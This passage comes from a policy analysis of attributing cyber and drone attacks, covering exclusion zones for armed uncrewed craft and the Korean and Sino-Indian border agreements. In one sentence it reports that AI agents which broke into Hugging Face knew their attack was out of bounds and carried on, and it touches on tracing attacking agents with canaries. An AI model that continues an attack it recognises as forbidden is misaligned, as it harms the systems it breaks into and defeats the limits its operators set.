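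AI agents also complicate the plan because Davis and colleagues expected much of the evidence to be on the victim's network, whereas a model provider may now hold the best records. An independent body could act as the authorised investigator in Chocron and colleagues' protocol, which would be better than leaving each victim to contact every provider. The body would need agreements with providers in advance, and any provider that was also a member would have to stand aside when its own model was involved.

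The accused may reject evidence even when it is published. In 2013 the security company Mandiant linked a hacking group to a unit of the Chinese army and released more than 3,000 technical indicators, far more than Anthropic published about GTG-1002. China still called the accusation groundless. Davis and colleagues argue that international investigations can nevertheless convince others. North Korea denied sinking the South Korean warship Cheonan in 2010, and Russia denied any part in the destruction of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, but the investigators' findings were generally accepted in both cases.

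Nine years after the RAND report, no such consortium appears to exist.

### How chemical-weapons investigators name perpetrators

The nearest working example is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its joint investigation with the UN blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, and Russia ended the investigation with a Security Council veto in November 2017. The following June, the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let it identify perpetrators itself. Russia opposed the change but could not block it, because the members can decide by a two-thirds majority.

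The OPCW's new team was backed by a treaty, but Syria refused to let it in. The team published its first findings in April 2020, three years after the attacks it investigated, and blamed the Syrian air force. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights. The penalty was mild, but it followed from an agreed process and did not depend on one government's claims.

The attack on the town of Douma in April 2018 shows how little such a process can do in a crisis. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites a week later. The OPCW's team did not formally blame the Syrian air force until January 2023, too late to inform the allies' decision, though its finding supported their account of who was responsible.

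A cyber version would start with a weaker legal basis, because no treaty bans cyberattacks the way one bans chemical weapons. Davis and colleagues note that the United States had said it would not support such a ban. An investigator who proved who had sent an attack might still have to argue about which rule it had broken.

### The UN's norms and its new permanent forum

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for cyberspace. The second, which UNIDIR (2023) calls norm B, is that states should consider all relevant information after an incident, including the wider context, the difficulty of attribution and the extent of the damage. The experts also said that states should substantiate their accusations, and that tracing an attack to a country's territory may not be enough to blame its government.

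This is sensible advice, but it sets no standard of proof and no deadline, and it leaves each state to judge its own case. The accused can call an accusation unsubstantiated even if the accusing government says it has weighed everything. All UN members endorsed the norms in 2021, but CSIS's *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms* concludes that agreement alone has not been enough.

States disagree about what public attribution is for. Ukraine told a UN meeting in July 2026 that public attribution and sanctions were a joint protest against malicious behaviour, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). Russia had just complained of "baseless accusations" and said some delegations had come to settle political scores. A Carnegie Endowment publication records that American and Chinese researchers who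 studied the subject together also found differences between their countries, including over how to settle disputes.

The July meeting was the first full session of the Global Mechanism, a permanent UN forum on cybersecurity that replaced a series of temporary ones. According to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*, the forum works by consensus, which in practice gives every state a veto. Any state that expected to be investigated could therefore block the forum from creating an attribution body.

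Disputes over procedure have taken up much of the forum's time so far. States blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part. A single objection, with no reason given, was enough to block an applicant. Many of the 50 were network operators and researchers of the kind who hold technical evidence. Russia, supported by Iran, has insisted that the forum's two specialist groups also decide by consensus, according to Global Partners Digital (2026). The groups are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026.

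The forum's most useful contribution to attribution may be the directory it inherited of officials each state has named as contacts for cyber incidents. EU Cyber Direct thinks that turning this directory into a working channel for crises is one of the more plausible early results. At the July meeting, Russia emphasised both improving the directory and adopting legally binding agreements, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out what had happened because one asked the other about some passwords, and two governments trying to do the same would at least need to know whom to contact.

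### Whether better attribution restores thresholds

Supporters of better attribution argue that a state will respect a limit if it expects its victim to identify it as the attacker and respond. This deterrent works only if the evidence arrives before the victim's leaders have to act, the people whose support they need believe the evidence, and the leaders are willing to respond.

A hypothetical example shows how these conditions combine. Suppose an attacker expects a 60 percent chance that the victim will identify it in time, a 70 percent chance that the victim's allies will then believe the finding, and a 50 percent chance of a serious response if they do. The overall chance of a serious response is 21 percent. Better tracing that raised the first figure to 90 percent would raise the overall chance only to about 32 percent. If the attacker were sure that the victim would never respond, better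 tracing would not raise it at all.

Tracing agents could make attribution much faster. Britain and the United States took almost eight months to blame Russia for NotPetya, and Germany took four weeks over Leipzig. A provider that had agreed to cooperate could search for an exact string very quickly, perhaps during the attack. An international body would be much slower, because it would have to select a case, investigate it and wait for the accused to respond. Its findings could help to justify sanctions, but they could rarely guide a decision about self-defence.

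Persuading the public may matter less than supporters of an independent body suppose. The attacker already knows what it did, so a victim that wants to deter another attack could show it the evidence in private. Public proof matters more for winning allies' support for sanctions and for warning other states against similar attacks.

The argument for better attribution is often weakest where it assumes that states will respond once they know who attacked them. The United States knew at once whose fighter had hit its drone over the Black Sea in 2023 but did not retaliate militarily, and better attribution could not have changed that. Better attribution could help more with the unexplained drone flights over Europe, where governments often lack evidence, but canaries and cyber investigators would not help with those.

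### When certainty is dangerous

Making attribution too certain could also have drawbacks. Doubt can give leaders a way out of a confrontation, as it may have done for President Trump after Iran shot down an American drone in 2019. Governments also have other reasons to avoid naming a sender, as the flights over Europe showed, and a public finding could take that choice away from them.

The RAND proposal would increase this risk. Only the victim could request an investigation, but the victim might be a private company, and the consortium would publish whatever it found. A government could then face a public finding against a nuclear-armed rival at a time it had not chosen. Its domestic opponents would ask how it planned to respond, and on Schelling's account, doing nothing would look like acceptance.

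Governments that knew who had attacked them have usually shown restraint when the damage was small. Germany, for example, blamed Russia for trying to blow up an aircraft and responded mainly with diplomatic measures and sanctions. Doubt is also dangerous, since a frightened government may blame the wrong state. The objection is much stronger after an attack that kills many people, because a leader who knows who did it may find restraint politically impossible.

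The case for an independent body is strongest when investigators can prove who sent an attack but not whether anyone meant it. A canary can quickly link an agent to its operator, but evidence of intent may be on a machine that only the operator can open. In the hypothetical power-grid intrusion, quick tracing would only have strengthened the victim's mistaken belief that the rival intended it. An independent body could check the innocent explanation if the rival gave it the agents' records, but a military might rather remain under suspicion than let outsiders see how its weapons work.

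## The proposal for exclusion zones for armed uncrewed systems

Because investigators can seldom prove what an attacker intended, some proposals would have rivals ban certain machines from agreed areas. A machine found there would violate the ban regardless of its owner's intent. The most developed proposal concerns the Western Pacific, where the United States and China both plan to deploy large numbers of uncrewed ships and aircraft.

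### How the idea developed

CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, examined how military AI could start a war that neither side wanted. A commander can tell a human crew to "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war" and trust them to work out what that means. Horowitz and Scharre argued that an autonomous system would follow its programming even when the situation had made its instructions foolish, so a government that sent one into a crisis would be less able to change course.

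Horowitz and Scharre wrote that even the most advanced AI of the time could not understand broad guidance. Today's AI can, but the worry about control remains, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face understood that their attack was out of bounds and went ahead anyway.

The report proposed confidence-building measures, which are agreed practices, usually less formal than a treaty, that lower the risk of accidental conflict. The measures were marking autonomous systems so that others could recognise them, and keeping the systems out of some areas.

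CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), by the retired American submarine officer Thomas Shugart, applied these ideas to the Western Pacific, but its proposed zones would exclude armed uncrewed systems whether or not they were autonomous. According to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, an account by a participant in the project's workshop, the project treated remotely operated and autonomous craft alike because the difference between them is software, which a rival cannot inspect from a distance.

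Shugart gave the fullest description of the zones in War on the Rocks. The two countries would "define types of areas where uncrewed platforms would only be operated unarmed". Shugart thought neither would accept permanent restrictions in specific places, so either or both militaries would announce the actual areas when a crisis began. The CNAS (2024) press release similarly recommends "pre-defining potential exclusion zones".

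This timing is a problem if, as Schelling argued, a limit's force depends on what both sides already expect. Agreeing on the types of area in advance would help, but the two navies would still have to recognise a new line on the map just when they trusted each other least. It is also unclear what happens if only one side announces a zone. A side that promises to keep its own armed drones out may get nothing in return, and ordering the other side's drones out could look like a threat.

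The zones are a small part of the plan. Shugart would begin with a unilateral declaration, then make minor changes to existing agreements with China, and only later negotiate a fuller agreement that might include zones. The 2024 report's summary recommends the zones, but the five measures its conclusion lists for a fuller agreement do not include them.

### Markings, signals and notice of lost control

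Existing agreements barely cover uncrewed ships. In 2014 the United States and China signed a memorandum on safe encounters at sea and in the air. It draws on the definition of a warship in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. That definition requires external marks of nationality, a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline, as quoted in *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, an article from SCSPI, a Chinese research group on the South China Sea. An uncrewed boat seems to fail the crew requirement. Under the memorandum, commanders should not shine lasers at people, but there is no guidance on blinding a drone's cameras or jamming its control link.

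Shugart proposes to fill these gaps with standard signals, a promise not to blind or jam the other side's craft, and radio frequencies on which crewed ships could reach uncrewed ones. Ships and aircraft already broadcast their identity and position on civilian systems, and a rival can check those broadcasts against its own radar, so a false position would be easy to catch.

A mark that shows whether a craft is autonomous would be much less useful. A navy could paint the sign for "remotely operated" on a boat that steers itself, and observers could not tell. Even an accurate mark could help a rival. CNAS warns that a rival may provoke an uncrewed craft to see how it reacts, and would learn more if it knew it was testing software and not an operator.

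A government could issue a notice of lost control to tell the other side that a craft has "gone rogue". The notice would be most convincing if it came before any incident, because a government that waits until after a collision has an obvious reason to blame a malfunction. It would be more credible still if it allowed the other side to disable the craft, because an owner planning a deliberate attack would then be giving its target permission to stop it. But a navy might hesitate to announce that it had lost an expensive machine carrying secret equipment, and a craft that has lost its communications link may be unable to transmit its location.

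Under the fuller agreement, either side could exempt its uncrewed systems from the measures at any time and for any duration, although the ban on carrying nuclear weapons would always apply. This makes the agreement easier to sign but also much easier to leave. One advantage is that a state that wanted to send in armed drones would have to announce it or violate the agreement. The announcement would give its rival warning, though when tensions are high the rival might take it as notice of an attack.

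### The South China Sea exercise

CNAS tested the proposals in 2023 with the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. The players included current and former senior American officials, military officers, diplomats, academics and experts from AI companies, according to Founders Pledge, a charity that had given the project $100,000. Founders Pledge did not mention any Chinese officials. One participant thought that people had spent more hours on such measures that day than in all previous years.

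In the scenario, set in 2030, China was holding live-fire exercises in the Spratly Islands, and the United States sent a carrier strike group to support the Philippines. Both sides had many uncrewed craft in the area. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution divided the players into groups and gave each group a different set of measures that the two countries had adopted before the crisis.

Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports that the players concluded the United States and its allies should adopt the measures even if China refused or agreed and then cheated. Shugart told the publication that the United States would give up little, since it would probably program its craft to behave that way anyway. He also thought a public declaration would pressure China, and that predictable American craft would at least not add to the confusion.

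These are good reasons to follow safety rules even when others do not, much as it makes sense to drive carefully among reckless drivers. They do not apply as well to an exclusion zone, because a navy that keeps its armed drones out of an area while its rival sends them in accepts a military disadvantage there.

Shugart also concluded from the exercise that the measures might not work in a full-blown crisis. Both sides might set them aside because shooting down drones lets them escalate without killing people. The zones are therefore least likely to hold in the situation they are meant for. Shugart responds that rules followed in quieter times could prevent the accident that starts a crisis. That is plausible, and a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea did reduce collisions between American and Soviet warships, though Soviet ships still rammed American ones in 1988. But this argument supports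 everyday rules of conduct more than it supports zones.

### What a rival can check

The 2024 report recommends measures that a distrustful rival can verify, and sorts the facts about an uncrewed craft accordingly:

| Fact about the craft | Readily verifiable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Position and movement | Yes, once detected | Sensors can follow it |
| Weapons | Sometimes | They may be visible |
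| Markings and lights | Yes | They are visible |
| Identity broadcasts | Yes | Other sensors can confirm them |
| Remotely operated or autonomous | No | The difference is mostly software |
| Which state controls it | No | Several states may own the same model |
| Navy or contractor | No | Companies operate some craft for navies |
| Response to attack | No | It depends on programming or training |
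| Total number in an area | No | Many are small or hard to detect |

The last row is a problem for any exclusion zone, because the permitted number of armed uncrewed systems is zero. Observers can prove a breach with one clear sighting, but they can't conclude that everyone complied just because a month passes without one. Uncrewed submarines make compliance much harder to verify.

CNAS also lists the presence of nuclear weapons as hard to verify, yet the ban on carrying them is the one measure that neither side could suspend. The ban may still be worth having as a promise, but it does not follow the report's advice to limit measures to those rivals can verify.

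Inspectors on board could answer more of these questions, but China is unlikely to welcome them. According to the report, Chinese experts tend to think that inspections favour the stronger side, and China believes trust must come before verification, whereas Western governments hope verification will create trust. Rules that each side can check from its own ships are therefore more realistic.

### Three rules for one patrol area

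The effect of an exclusion zone depends heavily on what it forbids. Suppose an eastern and a western state both patrol a disputed reef and agree to restrict uncrewed craft in a square of sea 50 kilometres across, centred on the reef.

Shugart's version bans armed uncrewed craft from the zone. The eastern navy could look for missiles under a drone's wings or a gun on a boat's deck, but it could not see explosives packed inside a hull, which is how Ukraine arms many of its sea drones. The western navy could also put one sailor aboard an armed boat and call it crewed, or wait outside the zone. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour would take ten minutes to reach the reef from the zone's nearest edge, but a cruise missile at 900 kilometres an hour would take less than two. The rule would also stop some legitimate work, since robots that clear sea mines often carry explosive charges, and an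 armed drone might be protecting a supply ship.

Under the rule, a navy would detect a fleet more reliably than a single intruder. If the eastern navy had a 30 percent chance of getting a good enough look at each armed craft, a single craft would probably slip through. If the western navy sent ten, and each sighting was independent of the others, the east would have about a 97 percent chance of spotting at least one. This helps if the main fear is a surprise attack by many machines at once, but it gives much less protection against one drone that starts a crisis.

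The zone could ban **craft without a live human link**. The eastern navy could check for links by listening for radio signals. Silence would be suspicious, as it was over Zaporizhzhia, but a craft might seem silent because it uses a narrow beam to a satellite, which is hard to intercept. A signal also doesn't prove that anyone is paying attention at the other end, so the western navy could broadcast meaningless traffic from a fully autonomous boat. The eastern navy could put a compliant western boat in breach by jamming its link. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so the rule would ban most uncrewed submarines, including the gliders that measure temperature and salinity. An exception for craft that lose their link and head straight home would cover some accidents, but an attacker could also use it as an excuse.

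Under a rule against machine selection of targets, the eastern navy would see almost no evidence of a breach until an attack, because the western navy could switch a boat from operator to software control in seconds with no visible change. After an attack, the east would depend on wreckage, which might have sunk. Depending on its wording, the rule might also forbid some missiles that navies already have. CNAS says that the American Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile and the Israeli Harpy, which homes in on radar signals, probably meet some definitions of an autonomous weapon. If the rule covered crewed ships, it could stop them using automatic defences against incoming missiles.

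The rule against machine selection addresses the moral objection to autonomous weapons most directly, but it would be nearly useless as a shared limit, because neither side would know when the other had broken it. The ban on armed craft would work much better. A ban on all uncrewed craft would work better still, since nobody would have to get close enough to look for weapons. The two Koreas took roughly that approach when they barred drones from a strip along their border in 2018. A full ban would also rule out unarmed surveillance drones, which can calm a crisis by showing each side that the other is not preparing to attack. In a small area that crewed aircraft could watch instead, the full ban still seems worthwhile.

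### What a zone could add to attribution

In the patrol area, an armed drone would be in breach as soon as it crossed the line. The eastern state would not have to prove that software was in control, or that anyone in the western navy meant to threaten the reef. Wreckage and even complete computer records have often not been enough to settle those two questions.

It would still have to find out who sent the drone. If the two navies are the only ones nearby, the western state is the obvious suspect, but other states and armed groups can buy similar drones. A zone may help indirectly by reducing the number of armed drones in the area. When dozens pass through every week, investigators may not notice an attacking drone until it strikes. In the zone, every armed drone deserves attention, and patrols can try to trace it to the ship or beach it came from.

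A zone could also make it less urgent to identify a drone's owner. The two states could agree that either may disable any banned craft it finds there, and that doing so is not a hostile act. The eastern navy could then remove the drone without first settling whose it was. Each state would have consented to losing its own machines, which matters because a navy normally has no right to destroy another country's craft in international waters just for being there. Other countries would not have consented, so the arrangement would have a stronger legal basis if every country with craft in the area joined.

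An agreement on exclusion zones would need to address wreckage. The 2014 memorandum says that neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels or aircraft without consent, according to War on the Rocks. If the two countries extended it unchanged to uncrewed craft, as Shugart proposes, they would give up some of the best evidence about an intruder. An agreement could instead require the owner to permit a joint examination of anything recovered inside a zone. Navies would dislike that, but the other side would learn something even from a refusal.

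A breach would not be an armed attack, however. Confidence-building measures are usually political promises, so breaking one might justify a protest or a suspension of the agreement, but not a strike on the western state's ports. This limit is sensible, because treating the mere presence of a drone as a reason for war would be too dangerous when its owner could be unknown.

### Accidents, jamming and planted craft

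An exclusion zone makes even an accidental entry by an armed uncrewed system a breach. The stray Ukrainian drones that came down in the Baltic states in March 2026 would have violated any ban on armed drones there. A government could agree that nobody meant harm and still insist that the drones' owner had broken the rule. This is useful only if the agreed response to a breach is mild enough for both sides to accept when the entry really was an accident.

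If every intrusion ended with a lost drone and an apology, some states would exploit this by repeatedly sending drones to test a rival's defences and reporting each one as a malfunction. The agreement could limit this by counting every breach, whatever the explanation, but only if the drones' owner is known. After three breaches in a month, for instance, the owner might have to keep all its uncrewed craft a further 20 kilometres from the line until it had explained what went wrong.

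Jamming creates a different problem, because the eastern state could feed false satellite signals to a western drone, draw it across the line and then complain about the breach. A ban on jamming would discourage this, and the east could not easily hide a powerful transmitter. But jamming is also one of the mildest ways to stop an intruder, and under a blanket ban a patrol could only watch the drone or shoot it. The agreement should therefore allow jamming of banned craft once they are inside the zone.

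Planted craft are probably the hardest of these cases. A third party that wanted a confrontation could buy or capture a western drone, arm it and send it towards the reef. Outside a zone, it would have to stage something that looked like an attack, but inside one the drone's presence alone would count as a breach, so a zone could make it easier to frame somebody. Correct markings would prove little, because a forger would copy them. The best protection is to limit the automatic response to the machine itself and require separate evidence before punishing a state.

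### Defensive weapons and disputed waters

A ban on armed uncrewed craft would not affect the automatic guns on a crewed warship, but it could change which ships a navy sends. If the western state cannot use armed drones to escort its supply boats, it may send a frigate with 150 people aboard, and a collision or a mistaken shot would then be much more likely to kill someone. Shugart's zones would still admit unarmed drones, so patrols could remain largely uncrewed and governments could still shoot down a machine instead of a person. A total ban on uncrewed craft would remove that option, which is the best argument against it where the two sides already challenge each other daily.

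Agreeing on a zone's boundaries may be harder than enforcing them. China claims most of the South China Sea, while the United States insists on its right to sail through and fly over international waters there. An agreement to restrict drones around a reef could look to China like an admission that its forces need permission to operate in waters it considers its own, and to the United States like a retreat from freedom of navigation. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 got around a similar problem by stating that nothing in it strengthened or weakened anyone's territorial claims. A zone agreement could borrow that clause, but Antarctica had few soldiers and no shipping lanes, so governments gave up much less there than they would in the South China Sea.

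A square of open water also has no obvious boundary like a river or a coast, and published coordinates would only partly make up for this.

### Limits on area, duration and targets

The International Committee of the Red Cross and participants in the UN talks on autonomous weapons have also considered limits on area and time, but for a different purpose than an exclusion zone, which keeps weapons out of an area. These limits would confine an individual weapon to a set area and period so that the people using it can foresee what it will hit.

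In 2021 the Red Cross recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and restrict all others. In 2023 a UN group of experts agreed on much looser wording, under which states should limit a system's targets and the duration, area and scale of its use "when necessary".

| Proposal | Area | Duration | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shugart's zones | Armed uncrewed craft stay out of announced areas | During a crisis, unless suspended | No separate limit |
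| Red Cross | Confine each weapon's use, for example to places without civilians | Short enough for human judgement and control | Never people; for example, only objects that are military by nature |
| UN experts, 2023 | Limit "when necessary" | Limit "when necessary" | Limit "when necessary" |

The Red Cross's suggestion that autonomous weapons operate only where there are no civilians comes closest to a no-automation zone. In practice, it would bar these weapons from inhabited towns and cities. A city's boundary is much easier to recognize than that of a square of sea, but civilians also live and travel outside cities, and an observer would still have to show that a weapon was autonomous.

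The limit on targets would clearly have applied to the Zaporizhzhia strike. A battle tank is military by nature, but a petrol station can be a lawful target only because of how an army uses it. Software built to look for propane tanks would break the limit wherever its owner sent it. Examiners could prove this from the code without establishing who or what made the final choice on 6 July. This is an advantage over a rule against machine selection, but it depends on recovering readable code, and the proof comes after the attack.

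The two approaches also apply at different times. The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which grew out of the laws of war, while Shugart wants to stop a peacetime patrol from turning into a war. Even a strong agreement in Geneva might therefore do little to regulate the encounter at the reef until someone started shooting.

### The November 2026 conference

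UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. The convention's review conference, due to run from 16 to 20 November, was the main chance to start negotiating one. States went there to discuss a possible basis for an agreement, as Travers (2026) explained beforehand in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations.

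On 21 November the UN arms conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the text left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty.

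The convention has 128 parties and, like the UN's cybersecurity forum, decides by consensus. Most countries supported work towards a treaty, according to campaigners quoted by ABC News, but a majority was not enough. Some of the countries that object are among those whose drones are most likely to encounter a rival's in disputed waters or airspace. A treaty among the other countries, outside the convention, could set a standard but would not bind the objectors.

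Shugart's plan has the practical advantage that two navies could adopt it without asking anyone else. But no state appears to have accepted such a zone, either by agreement with a rival or by its own declaration.

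## Two borders where a class of force was banned, Korea and the Himalayas

Two pairs of neighbours have already tried something like Shugart's zones by banning a class of force near a disputed border. North and South Korea agreed in 2018 to keep drones and other aircraft away from the line between them, and India and China agreed in 1996 not to open fire near theirs. Neither agreement specifically banned autonomous systems, but the Korean one is the closer precedent because it covered every drone, whether or not anyone was steering it.

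### What the two Koreas agreed

The Korean defence ministers signed the agreement in Pyongyang on 19 September 2018. It measured distances from the Military Demarcation Line, which the armistice of 1953 drew through the middle of what is now the Demilitarized Zone. From 1 November 2018, each side had to keep its aircraft at least this far back:

| Type of aircraft | Western part of the line | Eastern part of the line |
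|---|---|---|
| Drones | 10 km | 15 km |
| Helicopters | 10 km | 10 km |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 20 km | 40 km |
| Balloons | 25 km | 25 km |

Commercial flights were exempt. So were jobs such as firefighting, rescue and farm work, provided the other side had notice.

The zone had no inspectors, so each side depended on its own radar and lookouts. South Korea's defence ministry promised to "thoroughly verify" the North's compliance, according to Shine's *DMZ goes quiet as historic peace pact between Koreas takes effect*. That promise would be hard to keep for small drones. In 2014 and 2017, people in the South had found crashed North Korean drones that the military had not noticed in flight, and one had photographed an American missile-defence site far from the border.

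If something went wrong, the two militaries were supposed to notify each other at once. A joint military committee was to discuss larger problems, but it never met. The agreement also set out four steps for dealing with an intruding aircraft: warnings by radio and signal, interception, warning shots, and finally military action. These steps make sense for an aircraft with a crew, but the warnings would have no effect on a drone following a preset route.

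According to an October 2018 analysis published by the Carnegie Endowment, the agreement would make an accident less likely to grow into a full-scale war if both sides carried it out. Shine reported that Washington was less keen on the no-fly zone, which would in effect rule out air-support drills near the border.

### The drones of December 2022

On 26 December 2022, five small North Korean drones crossed into South Korea, and one reached northern Seoul. The South sent up fighters and helicopters and fired about 100 rounds, but did not bring down any of the drones. One of its light attack aircraft crashed on the way. The South also flew surveillance drones into the North in reply, so both sides had broken the ban within hours.

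South Korea knew immediately whose drones they were but took longer to work out where they had been. The military denied that one had entered the restricted airspace around the presidential office, then admitted on 5 January that it had.

The UN Command, the American-led force that helps oversee the armistice, announced on 26 January 2023 that both Koreas had violated it by sending drones across the line, but that the South had been entitled to try to shoot down the North's drones. Seoul replied that its flights had been self-defence. The finding took only a month and faulted the UN Command's own ally, which gives it some credibility. But it applied the 1953 armistice, not the 2018 agreement, which had no independent investigator, and North Korea does not regard the UN Command as neutral.

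### How the zone ended

President Yoon Suk Yeol had warned in early January that he would consider suspending the agreement if the North intruded again. North Korea launched a spy satellite on 21 November 2023, and this, rather than drones, ended the zone. The South Korean cabinet met at 8 the next morning and approved suspending the no-fly clause from 3 that afternoon, according to Asia Business Daily's *Partial Suspension of Military Agreement Effectiveness Starting Today at 3 PM*. The suspension was to last until the two sides trusted each other again.

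The launch violated UN resolutions but not the no-fly zone. Seoul objected that the zone kept its surveillance aircraft too far from North Korean artillery, and the launch gave it an occasion to send them back. North Korea abandoned the whole agreement on 23 November. The South suspended the rest of it in June 2024, after the North had sent hundreds of balloons carrying rubbish across the border.

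A clear rule with published distances lasted five years and was then suspended in a single morning. The government that suspended it had decided that the zone's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. It was not responding to a hidden breach, so better detection would not have saved the rule.

### The drones over Pyongyang

By October 2024 the no-fly zone was no longer in force, although the armistice still was. On 11 October North Korea accused the South of flying drones over Pyongyang three times that month to drop propaganda leaflets. South Korea's defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, first denied it, and the military then said it could not confirm the claim. The North displayed a wrecked drone and said its flight data showed that it had been launched from Baengnyeong, a South Korean island.

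Most of what outsiders have since learned came from South Korea after its government changed. Yoon declared martial law in December 2024 and lost office the following April. In November 2025 a special prosecutor charged Yoon, Kim and a former head of military counterintelligence, alleging that they had used the drones to provoke the North and create a pretext for martial law. Yoon denied wrongdoing.

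If the prosecutor is right, North Korea identified the sender within days, while everyone else waited 13 months for a credible official account. But the North probably could not have worked out the motive from a wreck and some leaflets. The flights looked like propaganda, but the people behind them allegedly hoped the North would attack in response.

Schelling's account assumes that the side crossing a limit would prefer to go unpunished, but the alleged plan here depended on the victim responding. North Korea put artillery units on alert and made threats, but did not strike. A rule that required automatic retaliation for every breach would have given the planners the response they wanted.

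### Flights by three civilians

North Korea presented more wreckage on 10 January 2026 and accused the South of further drone flights. The South Korean military said it did not operate that type of drone, but Pyongyang had no reason to believe this after the South's conduct in 2024. *How the UN Command can help avert conflict with North Korea* (Bosack, 2026) says the episode could have grown into a wider confrontation, but the new president, Lee Jae Myung, quickly opened an investigation and promised to prevent a repeat.

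On 18 February the unification minister, Chung Dong-young, expressed regret to the North and said that three civilians had flown drones across the border four times. Sixteen months earlier, South Korea had been denying any drone incursions. The North had alleged only two flights this time, according to Asia News Network's *Seoul seeks to revive inter-Korean no-fly zone* (2026). Two of the drones had crashed in the North, so it may have missed the ones that returned.

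According to Xinhua's *S. Korean student, drone company officials get suspended terms over cross-border flights* (2026), the three, a graduate student and two officials of a drone manufacturer, wanted to film the area around the border town of Kaesong. In September a Seoul court gave them suspended prison sentences of six to eight months. It convicted them of flying drones heavier than two kilograms without reporting them first, and acquitted them of helping the enemy. The Korea Times' *3 civilians get suspended prison terms for flying drones into N. Korea* (2026) reports that prosecutors argued North Korea had extracted flight paths from a memory card, but the court found they had not proved that the drones carried one.

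The wreckage could not have shown North Korea that the flights were private, and so probably not acts of the South Korean state. Only an investigation inside the South could show who had launched the drones, so attribution depended on Seoul's willingness to hold one and publish an embarrassing result.

Chung wanted to bring back the no-fly zone to prevent more such flights. A zone would help only if the government also enforced it against its own citizens. Three people had flown drones into one of the most heavily armed countries in the world and received only suspended sentences for failing to report them. Any agreement that closes an area to drones should probably require each state to make private flights there a serious offence, and to tell the other side promptly when it catches somebody.

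### The American drone of July 2026

On 30 July 2026 South Korean forces detected a drone near the border and could not immediately tell whether it came from the North. Authorities told residents of the Cheorwon area to take shelter, according to The Korea Times' *U.S. military drone flies over inter-Korean border area, prompts civilian evacuation* (2026). The military briefly activated its alert for enemy drones and came close to preparing to shoot. The drone belonged to the US Marines, who were training with South Korean marines.

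The Americans had given notice the day before by texting a picture of the written notification, which included the planned altitude. A South Korean soldier apparently overlooked the altitude and did not pass the message on. The drone then flew high enough to need the air force's approval, which nobody had obtained. The Korea Times' *US drone mix-up caused by communication error at working level* (2026) quotes an official who also blamed a habit of not following the authorisation procedure.

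The two militaries identified the drone the same day, but they were close allies on a joint exercise, and one of them had announced the flight in advance. Rivals who agree on a zone with exceptions for notified flights should expect the same mistake, and they would have less reason to assume it was accidental. A rule with few exceptions would require fewer notifications, so fewer could get lost.

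### Attempts to bring the zone back

The zone does not appear to have been restored. Seoul announced in February 2026 that it would reinstate the zone without waiting for the North, but Washington did not agree (Asia Business Daily, *U.S. Opposes Partial Restoration of Sept. 19 Deal*, 2026). South Korea cannot easily ignore that objection, because the zone overlaps with areas under the UN Command, whose commander also leads the American forces in South Korea (Financial News, 2026). South Korea's opposition accused the government of catering to North Korea.

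By September the plan had lost momentum. Kang Shin-chul, then the nominee for defence minister, said only that he would review restoring the 19 September agreement in light of the security situation (오, 2026, *강신철 후보자 "9·19 복원, 안보환경 보며 검토"… 사관학교 통합·전작권 전환엔 '추진 의지'*, "Nominee Kang Shin-chul: restoring the 19 September agreement to be reviewed in light of the security environment").

The two sides also no longer agree on where the line is. Some of the old markers have disappeared, and South Korea says Northern soldiers building fortifications crossed the line 50 times in 2026. On 21 September mines wounded three South Korean soldiers. The South said the mines were North Korean and were on its own side of the line, in a place it says nobody disputes. The North denied responsibility. A month later Seoul proposed talks to locate the line and restore military hotlines, according to ABC News' *South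 Korea proposes military talks with North Korea* (2026). North Korea had ignored a similar offer the year before, and in November it rejected a call for dialogue from the UN secretary-general, according to Prokerala's *North Korea rejects UN chief's call for inter-Korean dialogue after mine blast* (2026). *Seoul must defend its understanding of border with North Korea, ex-general says* (Park, 2026) quotes a retired South Korean general and former negotiator who thinks there is now no agreed demarcation line.

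A disagreement between the two maps matters less for drones than for soldiers. If the maps differ by 200 metres, a rule that keeps drones 10 kilometres back on each side still leaves a gap of nearly 20 kilometres, and a drone that reaches Seoul or Kaesong has crossed the line on either map. For a soldier laying mines beside the line, 200 metres can make the difference between being on his own side and being on the other. A wide zone can therefore work even if the border is somewhat uncertain, though the zone's edges are still open to argument.

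### The firing ban in the Himalayas

The border between India and China is far more uncertain than the Korean one. The two countries fought a war over it in 1962 and have never settled where it runs. Their armies face each other across the Line of Actual Control, which is supposed to separate the territory each side holds, but they also disagree about where that line is.

In 1993 India and China agreed not to use or threaten force against each other along their disputed border. Under a 1996 agreement, neither side may open fire, set off blasts or hunt with guns or explosives within two kilometres of the line, except for routine practice on small-arms ranges. Combat aircraft, including reconnaissance planes, must stay ten kilometres away unless the other side permits the flight. The two countries also promised to limit tanks, heavy guns and missiles near the border, but left the numbers to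 be agreed later.

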